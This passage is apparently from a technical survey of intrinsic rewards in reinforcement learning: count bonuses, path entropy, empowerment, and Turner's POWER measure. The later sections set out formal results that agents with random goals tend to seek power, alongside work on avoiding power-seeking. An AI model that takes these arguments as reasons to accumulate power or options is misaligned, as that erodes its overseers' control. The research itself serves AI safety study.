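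Raw counts are of little use to an agent that sees images, since it rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Bellemare and colleagues replace them with *pseudo-counts*. They train a model that assigns a probability to every screen, and compare the probability ρ of a screen before the agent sees it with the probability ρ′ after the model has learned from one more sighting. The pseudo-count is the number of earlier sightings that would explain the rise:

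N̂ = ρ (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.94, so the screen is about as familiar as one seen twice. If it rises only from 0.02 to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196.

The best-known test of pseudo-counts was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent must navigate rooms full of traps and rewards are rare. Most earlier agents averaged close to zero. The new agent received a bonus of 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the screen's pseudo-count. This gives 0.5 for an entirely new screen and about 0.05 for one with a pseudo-count of 1. With this bonus, the agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

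### Distance from memory

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, reward an agent for getting to places that are many steps away from those it remembers. The agent keeps a memory of observations from the current episode and empties it when the episode ends. A trained network compares the present observation with each one in memory and judges whether the two lie within k steps of each other. The bonus, in its version for episodes of fixed length, is

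b = w (0.5 − C)

where w sets the scale and C is close to 1 if the agent could have got here from memory within k steps, and close to 0 if it couldn't. With w = 0.03, a distant place with C = 0.1 earns 0.012, and a nearby one with C = 0.9 costs the agent 0.012. The agent stores an observation only if its bonus passes a threshold. Otherwise the previous step would always be in memory, one step away, and nothing would ever count as new.

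The reachability bonus is high when the agent's present position was hard to reach from its earlier ones, so it doesn't measure how much the agent can reach next. It worked well as an aid to exploration. In random mazes without any task reward, agents trained on it scored 475 on a measure of the area they covered, compared with 191 for agents with no bonus and 72 for agents rewarded for observations they failed to predict. Agents rewarded directly for each new map cell, using coordinates that the others lacked, scored 796.

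In *Go Beyond Imagination* (Fu, Peng and Lee, 2023), the agent's memory holds the states it has visited in the episode and those a learned model predicts it could reach within k steps. The bonus at each step is the number of states added to this memory, multiplied by a count bonus of 1/√N, with N counted over all of training. On an open grid with k = 1, memory begins with five cells, the starting cell and its four neighbours. A step to the right adds three more, and a step back adds none. In a narrow corridor, each step forward adds one. The agent therefore earns more for moving into open space, until that space is in memory.

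### How evenly the agent spreads its visits

A designer can also reward variety over a whole run by using the entropy of the state occupancy d, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state:

H(d) = − Σ d(s) log₂ d(s)

In the antechamber with four buttons and γ = 0.9, an agent that always presses the same button spends 0.1 of its discounted time in the antechamber and 0.9 in one room, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it presses buttons at random, it spends 0.225 in each room and the entropy is 2.27 bits.

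An agent can't collect this entropy as a reward at each step, because entropy depends on the whole distribution. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) gives a procedure that avoids this problem. It estimates the occupancy of a mixture of all the policies trained so far, trains a new policy on a reward equal to the gradient of the entropy, adds that policy to the mixture and repeats. Apart from a constant, the reward is −log₂ d(s), which is 1 bit for a state that takes up half the agent's time and 4 bits for a state that takes up a sixteenth, so each new policy goes to states that the earlier ones seldom visited.

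High coverage and high entropy differ slightly. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that, for agents built on language models, entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of distinct states visited, but it also depends on how often each state recurs. An agent that spends eight steps on four states has an entropy of 2 bits if it visits each state twice, but only 1.55 bits if it visits one state five times and the others once each.

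A varied run also doesn't require varied choices at any one point. A cleaning robot that follows a fixed loop through 100 rooms has a visitation entropy of 6.64 bits over the long run, though its next room is always certain. Belikov describes the opposite case, an agent that stays in a small area with many states it can switch between. If it jumps at random among four neighbouring rooms, its next-state entropy and its visitation entropy are both 2 bits.

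### The entropy of future paths

The same mathematics can look forward from a state. Causal entropic forcing, which Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed in 2013, pushes a system toward positions from which its future is more varied:

F = T ∇S(x, τ)

S(x, τ) is the entropy of the paths of length τ that start at x, and T sets the strength of the force. For example, suppose an agent in a long corridor can step left, step right or stay, and all paths are equally likely. There are nine two-step paths from a cell in the middle, or 3.17 bits, and five from a cell at the end wall, or 2.32 bits, so the force points away from the wall. The number of cells within two steps also falls, from five in the middle to three at the wall.

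Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, turn path entropy into an objective for a learning agent and call it the maximum occupancy principle. The value of a state is

V(s) = expected sum over t of γᵗ [ α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choices are, and the second measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has chosen. A designer can emphasize either one by adjusting the weights α and β. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that entropy is the only measure of this kind that is smooth, gives more credit for less probable paths and adds up consistently along a path.

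With α = 1 and β = 0, an antechamber with four buttons is worth 2 bits if waiting is the only action possible in the rooms behind them. But if each room has four buttons of its own that do nothing, an agent inside gets 2 bits at every step for pressing them at random, which adds up to 20 bits with γ = 0.9. Each room's empowerment is zero in both cases.

Path-entropy agents can look purposeful. In a grid of four rooms where moving uses energy and food restores it, the path-entropy agent roamed through all the rooms when well fed and went straight for food when its energy ran low. It sought food because running out of energy would leave waiting as its only action from then on, so it would gain no more entropy. An agent rewarded for food lingered near one source.

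Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that this apparent will to survive comes from how the modeller divides the system into actions and states. The buttons that do nothing support this view, because if a dead agent kept its full list of actions, all without effect, the formula with β = 0 would rate death as highly as any state in the world.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared path entropy with empowerment on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. The agent had to visit a corner to find out whether it held food. The path-entropy agent crossed between the corners 13.3 times per thousand steps, while the empowerment agent settled near one of them. Part of the difference may come from the planning horizon. The path-entropy agent considered its whole discounted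 future, but the empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, and the other corner was eight steps away.

Empowerment over whole trajectories also distinguishes paths, but only by what the agent observes along the way, so two buttons with the same visible effects would still count as one option. In *The Journey is the Reward*, Binas, Ozair and Bengio (2019) trained an agent to push blocks so that an observer of the whole run could tell which of 256 codes it was sending. In one run, two different series of pushes produced the same picture, with all the blocks in the centre, but each series conveyed a different code.

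### What empowerment subtracts

The difference between an entropy bonus and empowerment shows in the formula for mutual information. For a given starting state,

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the variety of next states, and an agent that maximizes it alone will seek variety from any source. Empowerment subtracts H(S′ | A), the variety that remains once the action is known, because the agent doesn't control it.

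*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose display shows a digit in one of two colours. The agent's two buttons set the digit, and a coin toss sets the colour. If the agent presses the buttons equally often, the display has four equally likely appearances, so H(S′) is 2 bits. The colour is still uncertain once the button is known, so H(S′ | A) is 1 bit. The agent controls the difference, which is 1 bit. Replacing the coin with a random choice among 1,024 colours would raise H(S′) to 11 bits and H(S′ | A) to 10, but the difference would still be 1.

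Empowerment subtracts H(S′ | A), whereas the path entropy in the maximum occupancy principle adds it when β is positive. Tiomkin and colleagues describe a version of causal entropic forcing that is closer to empowerment because it keeps only the variation that the agent's first action produces.

### A noise screen, duplicate buttons and a dead end

The measures give different results in three simple situations. In the first, the agent can only watch a screen that shows a random one of 1,000 images at each step. In the second, the agent has 32 buttons that all lead to the same room. In the third, the agent reaches a place it has never visited, with no exit and nothing to do but wait.

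| Measure | Noise screen | 32 duplicate buttons | New dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible next states, in bits | 9.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Path entropy per step, actions only (β = 0) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Path entropy per step, actions and states (α = β = 1) | 9.97 | 5 | 0 |
| Visit-count bonus | High until images recur often | No extra for the room | Full bonus at first |
| Distance from memory | None if the network recognizes the images as one step apart | No extra | Full bonus if far from memory |
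| Entropy of visited states | Up to 9.97 | No extra | Rises with the first visits |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plain count of possible next states fails on the noise screen because it includes images that the agent can't choose. To exclude them, the count would have to be limited to states that the agent can reliably bring about, which is roughly what empowerment measures.

The visit-count bonus remains vulnerable to the screen for a long time. After 100,000 steps in front of it, the agent has seen each image about 100 times and still earns c/10 per step, compared with c/316 after the same number of steps in front of a blank wall. If the images never recur exactly, raw counts stay at zero and every image counts as new. Pseudo-counts help only if the model used to compute them generalizes across different bursts of static.

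Viteri and colleagues prove a related result for their machine. At the start, the agent must choose between turning on the display and inspecting the machine, which reveals whether an alarm will ever ring. When the scoring period is at least 64 steps, every policy that maximizes the count bonus skips the inspection. In a separate three-state example, every policy that maximizes the entropy of visited states goes to a state that is random and uninformative and stays there.

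The policies that maximize empowerment also skip the inspection, because a working display offers a bit of control and a dark one offers none. This is a failure by the standard of Viteri and colleagues, who judge a policy by what it learns about the world. It is less clearly a failure for an agent that wants to be able to do things, since the display does respond to its buttons. Belikov raises a similar worry about an agent that spends its time flipping a switch with many settings, which subtracting noise does not prevent.

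Savinov and colleagues tested their memory-based bonus in a maze task by covering a quarter of the agent's view with random noise. The average score fell from 26.2 to 18.7, while the score for agents rewarded for failed predictions fell from 23.8 to 7.7. But noise also makes the task itself harder to learn. Scores fell from 27.0 to 11.6 with no bonus, and from 56.7 to 38.8 with a bonus for reaching new map cells, which the noise can't affect. This last drop is 32 percent, slightly more than the 29 percent for the memory-based bonus, so there is little sign that the noise attracted the memory-based agents. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) warns that bonuses based on similarity to memory can still overvalue random states early in an episode, when the memory is nearly empty. Its remedy is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions, which stops when only noise remains.

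Duplicate buttons are mainly a problem for measures that count actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues intend their agent to prefer a room with more available actions even if the possible movements between states are the same. They also consider measuring action entropy relative to a default policy. If the default presses all buttons equally often, the 32 duplicates are worth nothing, but so are 32 buttons that lead to 32 different rooms. Action entropy alone can't distinguish the two cases because the difference is in the outcomes. A count bonus on state–action pairs rewards the agent for trying each duplicate. This is reasonable because the agent can't know that a button is a duplicate before pressing it.

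The dead end shows most clearly how measures of position differ from measures of history. It scores zero on every measure of what the agent can do from there, while all three bonuses based on visits reward going in. Fu and colleagues describe an agent at the mouth of an empty blind alley. A memory-based bonus like the one Savinov and colleagues use leads the agent to the far end, where the observation is most distant from memory. The bonus Fu and colleagues propose gives it no reason to enter, because the predicted cells are already in memory. In their experiments, an agent with this bonus learned within 3.5 million steps to leave an empty room alone, while an agent rewarded for first visits in each episode was still going in after 11 million steps.

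Counting reachable states works only as far as the agent can predict. If an alley is longer than the k steps it can predict, the far end is unknown and may contain a key. An agent that always stayed where it had the most known options would never find out. A novelty bonus rewards the decision to explore the alley, which can be a good one even if the alley turns out to be a bad place to be.

### When the agent has visited everything

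Suppose an agent has visited every state in its world N times. With a discount factor of 0.9, a count bonus of c/√N per step adds up to about 10c/√N, which falls from 10c when N is 1 to 0.1c when N is 10,000. A critic trained on the bonus would estimate the same value for an antechamber with 32 buttons as for a broom cupboard, and that value would keep shrinking as the agent revisited them. Viteri and colleagues find that in their machine the total count bonus grows without limit under every policy, while the average per step falls to zero, so the agent has no lasting reason under either measure to prefer one policy to another. Fu and colleagues want the bonus to fade so that it doesn't distort the final policy. In environments that change from episode to episode, it faded too slowly, so they reduced its weight on a fixed schedule.

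A bonus based on episodic memory returns each time the memory is cleared, so it need not fade over training. But it depends on when the agent reaches a place as well as on the place itself, so the same corridor earns a bonus on the first pass and none on the second. In Savinov and colleagues' agents, the critic received the current image but not the memory, so it could learn only an average value over the histories that might have led to that image.

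The entropy bonus for visited states doesn't fade either. In a world of 100 states that the agent visits equally often, each state earns 6.64 bits indefinitely, so the bonus gives no reason to prefer any of them. If the layout makes equal visits impossible, the bonus can even be lower in more useful states. For example, an agent that must return to a hall after visiting each of its four side rooms spends half its time in the hall and an eighth in each room. The hall then earns 1 bit and each room earns 3, even though the agent can reach four rooms in one step from the hall and only the hall from a room. The count bonus also favours the rooms, by a factor of two. A critic might rank the hall differently because it also adds up later bonuses.

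Unlike a novelty bonus, a count of reachable states doesn't fall as the agent visits them. If a new wing with 32 rooms opens off the hall, the count in the hall rises and stays high while the doors are open. The rooms are also novel at first, but their novelty wears off as the agent explores them. If the doors then lock, the reachable count falls at once, while the agent's visit counts for the rooms stay the same. The agent still has to learn what it can reach, so its estimate changes with experience, but repeated updates can bring a critic close to the true count because exploring doesn't change it. A novelty bonus is a weaker candidate for something a critic might store permanently as the value of a state, because the agent's own visits keep lowering the quantity the critic is trained to predict.

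A novelty bonus can guide learning better than an empowerment bonus, depending on the task. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) compared a novelty bonus with one modelled on empowerment. In a chain of three rooms, agents with the novelty bonus took 0.33 million steps on average to solve the task, against 0.67 million with the empowerment-like bonus. In a task that required fetching a key, agents with the empowerment-like bonus were faster, at 0.21 million steps against 0.28 million.

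*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison, covering 24 intrinsic rewards. Agents explored without a task, and the researchers then tested how useful the resulting *world model*, a learned simulator of the environment, was for new tasks. Rewards based on curiosity did best overall. Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime, did best in the image-based tests that required combining skills. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, many of the rewards based on control over outcomes gave no benefit. Keller and colleagues suspect that the methods for estimating mutual information work poorly on images, so this result may reflect the estimates more than the idea of control. In the tests of adaptation to a new task, they discarded the actor and critic and kept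 only the world model and the recorded experience, so the benefit of the novelty bonus came through what the agent had learned about its environment and didn't depend on keeping the critic that had predicted the bonus.

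## Power-averaged value and its mathematical link to empowerment

Unlike empowerment, which measures an agent's control without reference to any goal, power-averaged value (POWER) is defined using goals. Turner and colleagues base it on a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value of a state measures how well an agent can do from that state at the single goal expressed by a reward function R, so they average it over many reward functions.

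The plain average has two defects. It includes the reward for the starting state, which the agent receives whatever it does. It also grows with the discount factor. An agent stuck in a room whose reward averages 0.5 has an average value of 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, although it controls nothing in either case. Turner and colleagues correct for both:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

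Here V*_R(s) is the optimal value of s when the reward function is R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state. The remaining rewards begin one step later and have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ / (1 − γ). The factor in front divides by that total, so POWER is an average reward per step. For the agent stuck in the room, POWER is 0.5 at every discount factor.

The formula takes the value of the best policy for each reward function and then averages these values, so it describes an agent that knows its goal before it acts.

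### How POWER grows with the number of options

In the antechamber with k buttons, the best policy goes straight to the best room and stays there. With γ = 0.9 and rooms worth 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the optimal value was 8.1. Multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.9, the reward of the best room. POWER is therefore the average of the largest of k draws between 0 and 1. All k draws fall below x with probability xᵏ, so the largest exceeds x with probability 1 − xᵏ, and

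POWER = ∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = k / (k + 1)

This gives 1/2 for one button, 4/5 for four and 32/33 for 32. The discount factor drops out because every room is one step away and the agent can stay in it. The discount factor does matter in another of Turner and colleagues' examples, which amounts to a room with a balcony where the agent can stay for only one step. If both places have uniform random rewards, the room's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), or 0.59 when γ is 0.9. If the agent could stay on the balcony, the room's POWER would be 2/3.

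Empowerment and POWER rank the antechambers in the same order but grow differently, and POWER's growth depends on the reward distribution. The last column below assumes a building with 64 rooms, where one room chosen at random gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing.

| Buttons | Empowerment (bits) | POWER, uniform rewards | POWER, one paying room in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.016 |
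| 4 | 2 | 0.800 | 0.063 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.970 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.985 | 1.000 |

When rewards are uniformly distributed, the last 32 buttons add almost no value, because one of the first 32 rooms is nearly always good enough. When only one room has a reward, they add as much value as the first 32 did. Empowerment increases by one bit in both cases.

A dead end can have the highest POWER if the reward distribution is lopsided enough, for instance if every goal in the distribution rewards being there. Turner and colleagues therefore ask what holds for most ways of assigning rewards to states. Suppose a first antechamber leads only to room A and a second leads to rooms B and C. Whenever the rewards favour the first antechamber, swapping the rewards of A and B makes them favour the second. Of the six ways to assign three different rewards to the rooms, four favour the second antechamber. Their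 general theorem covers any state X whose options include a copy of another state Y's options. For any bounded reward distribution, shuffling which states get which rewards produces at least as many versions in which X has more POWER than Y as versions in which it has less.

Moving to a state with less POWER can be optimal for most reward functions. In one small environment, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to one with 2/3, yet north-east is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. POWER is a mean, so large gains on a few reward functions can outweigh small losses on many.

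POWER also becomes less informative for far-sighted agents when every move is reversible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ = 0.99. Empowerment in mazes similarly varies less between positions when the horizon is long.

### Agents that don't know the best policy

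POWER is calculated from the optimal policy for each reward function, even if the agent could not find that policy. For example, it counts buying the winning lottery ticket as a way to get rich, although the agent doesn't know which ticket will win. Turner and colleagues give a second version for agents with limited knowledge. It replaces each optimal policy with the policy the agent would actually use if it had the corresponding goal, and averages the results in the same way.

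Their example amounts to a building with two halls, each with an astronomically large number of buttons. In the left hall, half the buttons lead to room 1 and half to room 2. In the right hall, one button leads to room 3, one leads to room 4, and all the others lead to room 5. An agent that tries buttons at random soon learns how to reach rooms 1, 2 and 5, but would practically never find rooms 3 and 4. With uniform rewards and an agent patient enough that only the final room matters, the scores are:

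| What the agent knows | Entrance | Left hall | Right hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The way to rooms 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

At the entrance, the agent's POWER rises from 1/2 to 5/6 through learning alone, so it can gain power without moving. Its knowledge also affects which way it should move. The left hall is better if it knows three rooms, and the right hall is better if it knows all five. The difference resembles the one between effective and potential empowerment, since an agent with its present skills may be able to use only part of what a place allows.

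*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results on power-seeking from optimal policies to a wide range of decision procedures that can be redirected by changing their parameters. This matters because trained agents rarely find an optimal policy.

### Situations that no measure of power can rank

Every value of POWER depends on a reward distribution. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines how far situations can be ranked by power with almost no assumptions about goals. Tarsney represents a situation by the set of lotteries it offers. Each strategy the agent could follow gives a lottery, which is a list of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. The agent's goal is a random assignment of utilities to outcomes. The distribution over these assignments must treat all outcomes alike, leave no assignment out,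 and almost never make the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

Under these assumptions, if situation X offers every lottery that Y offers and some others, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose X than Y. If Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside the set that X offers, the agent is practically certain to choose X, because for any goal, X offers a lottery slightly better than Y's best.

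Information that takes no time or resources to get can enlarge the set but never shrink it. Suppose the antechamber's four buttons are unlabeled and the agent has no idea which room each one leads to. Every button then gives the same lottery, a quarter chance of each room. Once the agent has read a sheet of labels, it can choose any room for certain, and it can still get the old lottery by pressing a button at random. In this model, such information is therefore a form of power.

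In most real choices, each situation offers something the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations can predict such choices for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One situation lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it give one outcome of its choice a probability of 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

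| Goals or measure | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.42 | 0.21 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. POWER with uniform rewards is exactly equal in the two situations, while empowerment is twice as high for ruling out an outcome as for favouring one. Both results depend on assumptions that don't follow from ignorance about the agent's goals. POWER depends on the choice of reward distribution, which is at least explicit, and empowerment depends on the decision to count distinguishable outcomes in bits.

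The gaps matter less for an agent that might come close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for any goal, so absolute power must be at the top of every ranking.

A crude distribution over goals can still be useful. In gridworld experiments, Turner rewarded agents for a task but penalized them for changing their ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. The agents behaved cautiously and still did the task, even when the auxiliary goals were random and carried no information about what the designers wanted.

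### One set of futures behind both measures

One can calculate both empowerment and POWER from the set of futures that the agent can reach from a state s. The state occupancy of each policy that starts in s is a point in space, with one coordinate per state. The points for all possible policies form a flat-sided shape, which is the set of reachable futures. For the antechamber, this shape is a line segment with two buttons, a triangle with three, and a tetrahedron with four. Policies that always press the same button are at the corners, and policies that randomize lie between them.

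A reward function points in some direction in this space. Because a policy's value is its occupancy weighted by the rewards and divided by 1 − γ, the best policy is the point of the set that lies furthest in the reward's direction. In these terms,

POWER(s) = (1 / γ) × average over R of [ max over d of Σ d(s′) R(s′) − (1 − γ) R(s) ]

where d ranges over the reachable occupancies. POWER is thus the average, over rewards, of how far the set extends in each reward's direction, with the same corrections as before. In the earlier example with four rooms, the furthest point reaches 0.81, and dividing by γ gives 0.9 again.

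Empowerment measures the size of the same set in another way, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between two probability distributions p and q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [ p(s) / q(s) ]

The divergence of p from q is the average evidence, in bits, that an observation drawn from p provides against the hypothesis that it came from q. If p always gives room 1 and q gives each of four rooms equally often, the divergence is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If p and q are the same, it is zero. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can change when p and q are swapped. In this example the reverse divergence is infinite, because q gives rooms that p rules out.

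Ji and colleagues prove that the potential empowerment of a state is the radius of its set of reachable occupancies, measured by this divergence:

E_pot(s) = min over q of max over p of D(p ‖ q)

Here p ranges over the reachable occupancies and q over all distributions on states. Empowerment is the largest divergence of any reachable occupancy from the centre q, where q is chosen to make that largest divergence as small as possible. In the antechamber with four buttons and γ = 0.9, the centre assigns 0.1 to the antechamber and 0.225 to each room. Each corner assigns 0.1 to the antechamber and 0.9 to one room, so its divergence from the centre is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.225) = 1.8 bits, which matches the earlier calculation.

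The theorem holds because mutual information is the average divergence of the individual skills from their mixture. Maximizing it puts more weight on the skills furthest from the mixture, which pulls the mixture toward them until all the skills in use are equally far away. The scores in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm are these divergences, so the algorithm converges when the skills in use have equal scores.

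Ji and colleagues also translate the radius into waiting times. Suppose somebody starts each run in the antechamber and follows a randomly chosen skill until a random stopping time. It takes 1/0.225, or 4.4, runs on average until one ends in room 3. If they use the skill for room 3 every time, it takes 1/0.9, or 1.1, runs on average. That is a quarter as many, which corresponds to a saving of 2 bits. Averaging the saving over all the places where runs end gives 1.8 bits again, because a tenth of runs end in the antechamber, where the saving is zero.

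The centre in this theorem is a distribution over states and need not correspond to the middle of a map. In one of Ji and colleagues' gridworlds, a key opens areas that are otherwise closed. An agent that maximizes potential empowerment there fetches the key before going to the middle of the grid, because the middle gives access to many more futures with the key than without it.

Both measures describe the size of one set, so neither can fall when the set grows. If somebody adds a fifth button to the antechamber, the agent can still reach every occupancy it could reach before. The furthest point in each direction is at least as far out, and the ball that encloses the set is at least as large. A comparison of two different starting states must leave out the first step, as POWER does, because otherwise the sets differ just in where they start. Renaming the rooms also changes neither measure,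 as long as all rooms have the same independent reward distribution. Empowerment and POWER therefore agree wherever one situation offers everything another does, which is also where Tarsney's ranking needs no further assumptions. Even then, one measure may rise while the other stays the same, because a new option can extend the set in some direction and still lie inside the old ball.

### From empowerment to average reward

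Ji and colleagues also prove that empowerment guarantees a certain amount of reward. Suppose an agent has learned a set of skills from state s without a task. It then learns its reward function and picks the best skill. Averaged over reward functions, the expected reward at the random stopping time is

J(s) = average over r of [ max over skills z of the expected reward under z ]

The rewards of the different states are independent Gaussian draws with a mean of zero. The variance for each state is 1/b, where b is the state's share in a reference distribution, usually the uniform one. This scaling ensures that nothing changes when a modeller splits one state into two equivalent halves. The theorem is

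J(s) ≥ I(Z; S₊) / (c √(2π))

where I is the mutual information between the skill's code and the state where the run ends. It is in nats, the unit that belongs to natural logarithms, with 1 bit equal to 0.693 nats. The constant c is the highest value that ln(1 + x)/√x reaches, about 0.8, so the guarantee is roughly half the information in nats.

The proof has two steps. For any reward function, the best skill does at least as well as the better of two alternatives, one particular skill and a skill picked blindly. The better of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. Because rewards average zero, only half the gap remains after averaging over reward functions. The gap is Gaussian, and its standard deviation is the distance between that skill's occupancy and the mixture of all the skills, with each state's difference divided by √b. Half the average size of a Gaussian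 is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), which gives

J(s) ≥ distance / √(2π)

The other step shows that the information is at most c times the typical distance between skills. If an agent's skills convey a lot of information, they must therefore be far apart, so they yield different amounts of reward under most reward functions.

As a simple check, suppose that each of four skills leads with certainty to its own room, that only time spent in the rooms counts, and that b is 1/4 for each room. The rewards then have a standard deviation of 2. The largest of four standard Gaussian draws averages 1.03, so J is 2.06. The information is 2 bits, or 1.386 nats, so the theorem's lower bound on J is 1.386 / 2.02 = 0.69. The bound holds but is only a third of the true value. Nearly all of the loss comes from the first step, which compares a single skill with a blind choice. The distance here is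 √3, or 1.73, which already gives a bound of 0.69.

The guarantee is weaker when there are more outcomes or less control. With 32 rooms and the same assumptions, J is about 11.7 and the bound is 1.7. With four rooms and unreliable buttons, each leading to its own room 32.5 percent of the time and to each of the others 22.5 percent, J is 0.21 and the bound is 0.007. Weak control reduces the information much faster than the reward, because the reward shrinks in proportion to the distance between skills, while the information shrinks in proportion to the square of that distance. Ji and colleagues found both patterns in their small environments.

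The theorem also links empowerment to POWER. Under these rewards the correction for the starting state averages to zero, and no learned skill can do better than the optimal policy. POWER is therefore at least as high as J, and so at least as high as the potential empowerment in nats divided by 2.02. (Turner and colleagues define POWER for bounded rewards, but the same formula works for Gaussian ones.)

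A lower bound doesn't rank states, however. Suppose the building with four rooms also has an antechamber with buttons for just two of them. An agent there gets 1.13 on average. An agent in the antechamber with four buttons gets 2.06, but the bound guarantees it only 0.69, so the theorem alone doesn't show that it is better off. Ji and colleagues give examples in which the state with higher empowerment has the lower average reward, and prove that the guarantee can fail in continuous spaces or when rewards vary more in some states than in others.

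### From attained goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the same two ideas, but start with the goals that an agent can attain. In their model, a robot assists a person who has one of N equally likely goals, no two of which can be attained in the same run. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a measure of such a person's power in 2026. In its simplest form, it is the logarithm of a sum, found by adding up the probability of attaining each goal if the person pursued it. With four goals, each attainable with probability 0.9, the sum is 3.6 and the measure is 1.85 bits.

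Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a chain of inequalities:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

*Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the person's goal and the trajectory that results, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. The floor comes from an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. If people attain their goals nine times in ten, this guess is wrong at most one time in ten. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain with an error rate of e:

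floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

As before, h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. For four goals and e = 0.1, the floor is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits. It rises to 2 bits when every goal is certain to succeed.

The other inequalities are easier to see. The goal can affect the trajectory only through the person's actions, so the trajectory can't contain more information about the goal than the actions convey. Empowerment, measured here over whole trajectories and with reactions allowed, is the maximum the actions can convey under any way of behaving, so it is at least as large. A person who can attain each of four goals nine times in ten must therefore have an empowerment of at least 1.37 bits.

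Realistic goals often overlap. For example, one master key can serve several errands. A second version of the floor accounts for this by comparing how often people satisfy the goal they pursue with how often a run would satisfy a goal picked at random. If the success rate stays at 0.9 but each run satisfies two of the four goals on average, the floor falls from 1.37 to 0.53 bits, because a success is then weaker evidence of what the person wanted.

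An agent whose goals are largely attainable must be empowered. The converse does not hold, because an empowered agent may control only things that none of its goals involve, and so be unable to attain any of them.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also measured how closely the quantities agree in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, with eight actions and five outcomes per state. They treated every outcome as a possible goal. The chain held in all 50,000 states. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. In this set-up the floor ranks states by the average chance of attaining a goal, which is the same as POWER when one outcome, chosen at random, is worth 1 and the others nothing. The rank correlation between empowerment and the floor was 0.58, so they put about 79 percent of pairs of states in the same order. Agreement declined in larger environments.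 The set-up was favourable to empowerment because every outcome the agent could influence was also a possible goal.

### The AI Empowerment Hypothesis

Salge and colleagues conjectured that empowerment gives an artificial agent a motivation that needs no task and leads to behaviour that helps with a range of goals. They called this the AI Empowerment Hypothesis and supported it with examples such as balancing a pole and finding the central cells of a maze. They also noted an exception, which is that an agent that maximizes empowerment won't seek out a goal state where empowerment is low. They left open when maximizing empowerment helps with a task that is specified only later.

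Ji and colleagues describe their bound as a partial answer to that question. In a world with a finite number of states and rewards spread evenly over them, an agent in a highly empowered state is guaranteed to have skills that earn at least a minimum reward on average, whatever the layout. This supports the hypothesis, because empowerment is defined without reference to reward. But the bound concerns averages, so another state may still be better for an individual goal. It also covers only what an agent with suitable skills could earn from a state. An agent that moves to a highly empowered state and stays there earns nothing extra until it learns the skills and somebody gives it a goal.

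The chain of inequalities is consistent with the bound, even though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues find that empowerment guarantees nothing about attaining goals, because the two results assume different kinds of goals. Ji and colleagues give every state its own independent reward, so any control over where the agent ends up is useful for some goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow a short list of goals that may concern only a few features of the world, in which case control over the other features is useless. People's goals are probably closer to the short list. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues remark, people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies.

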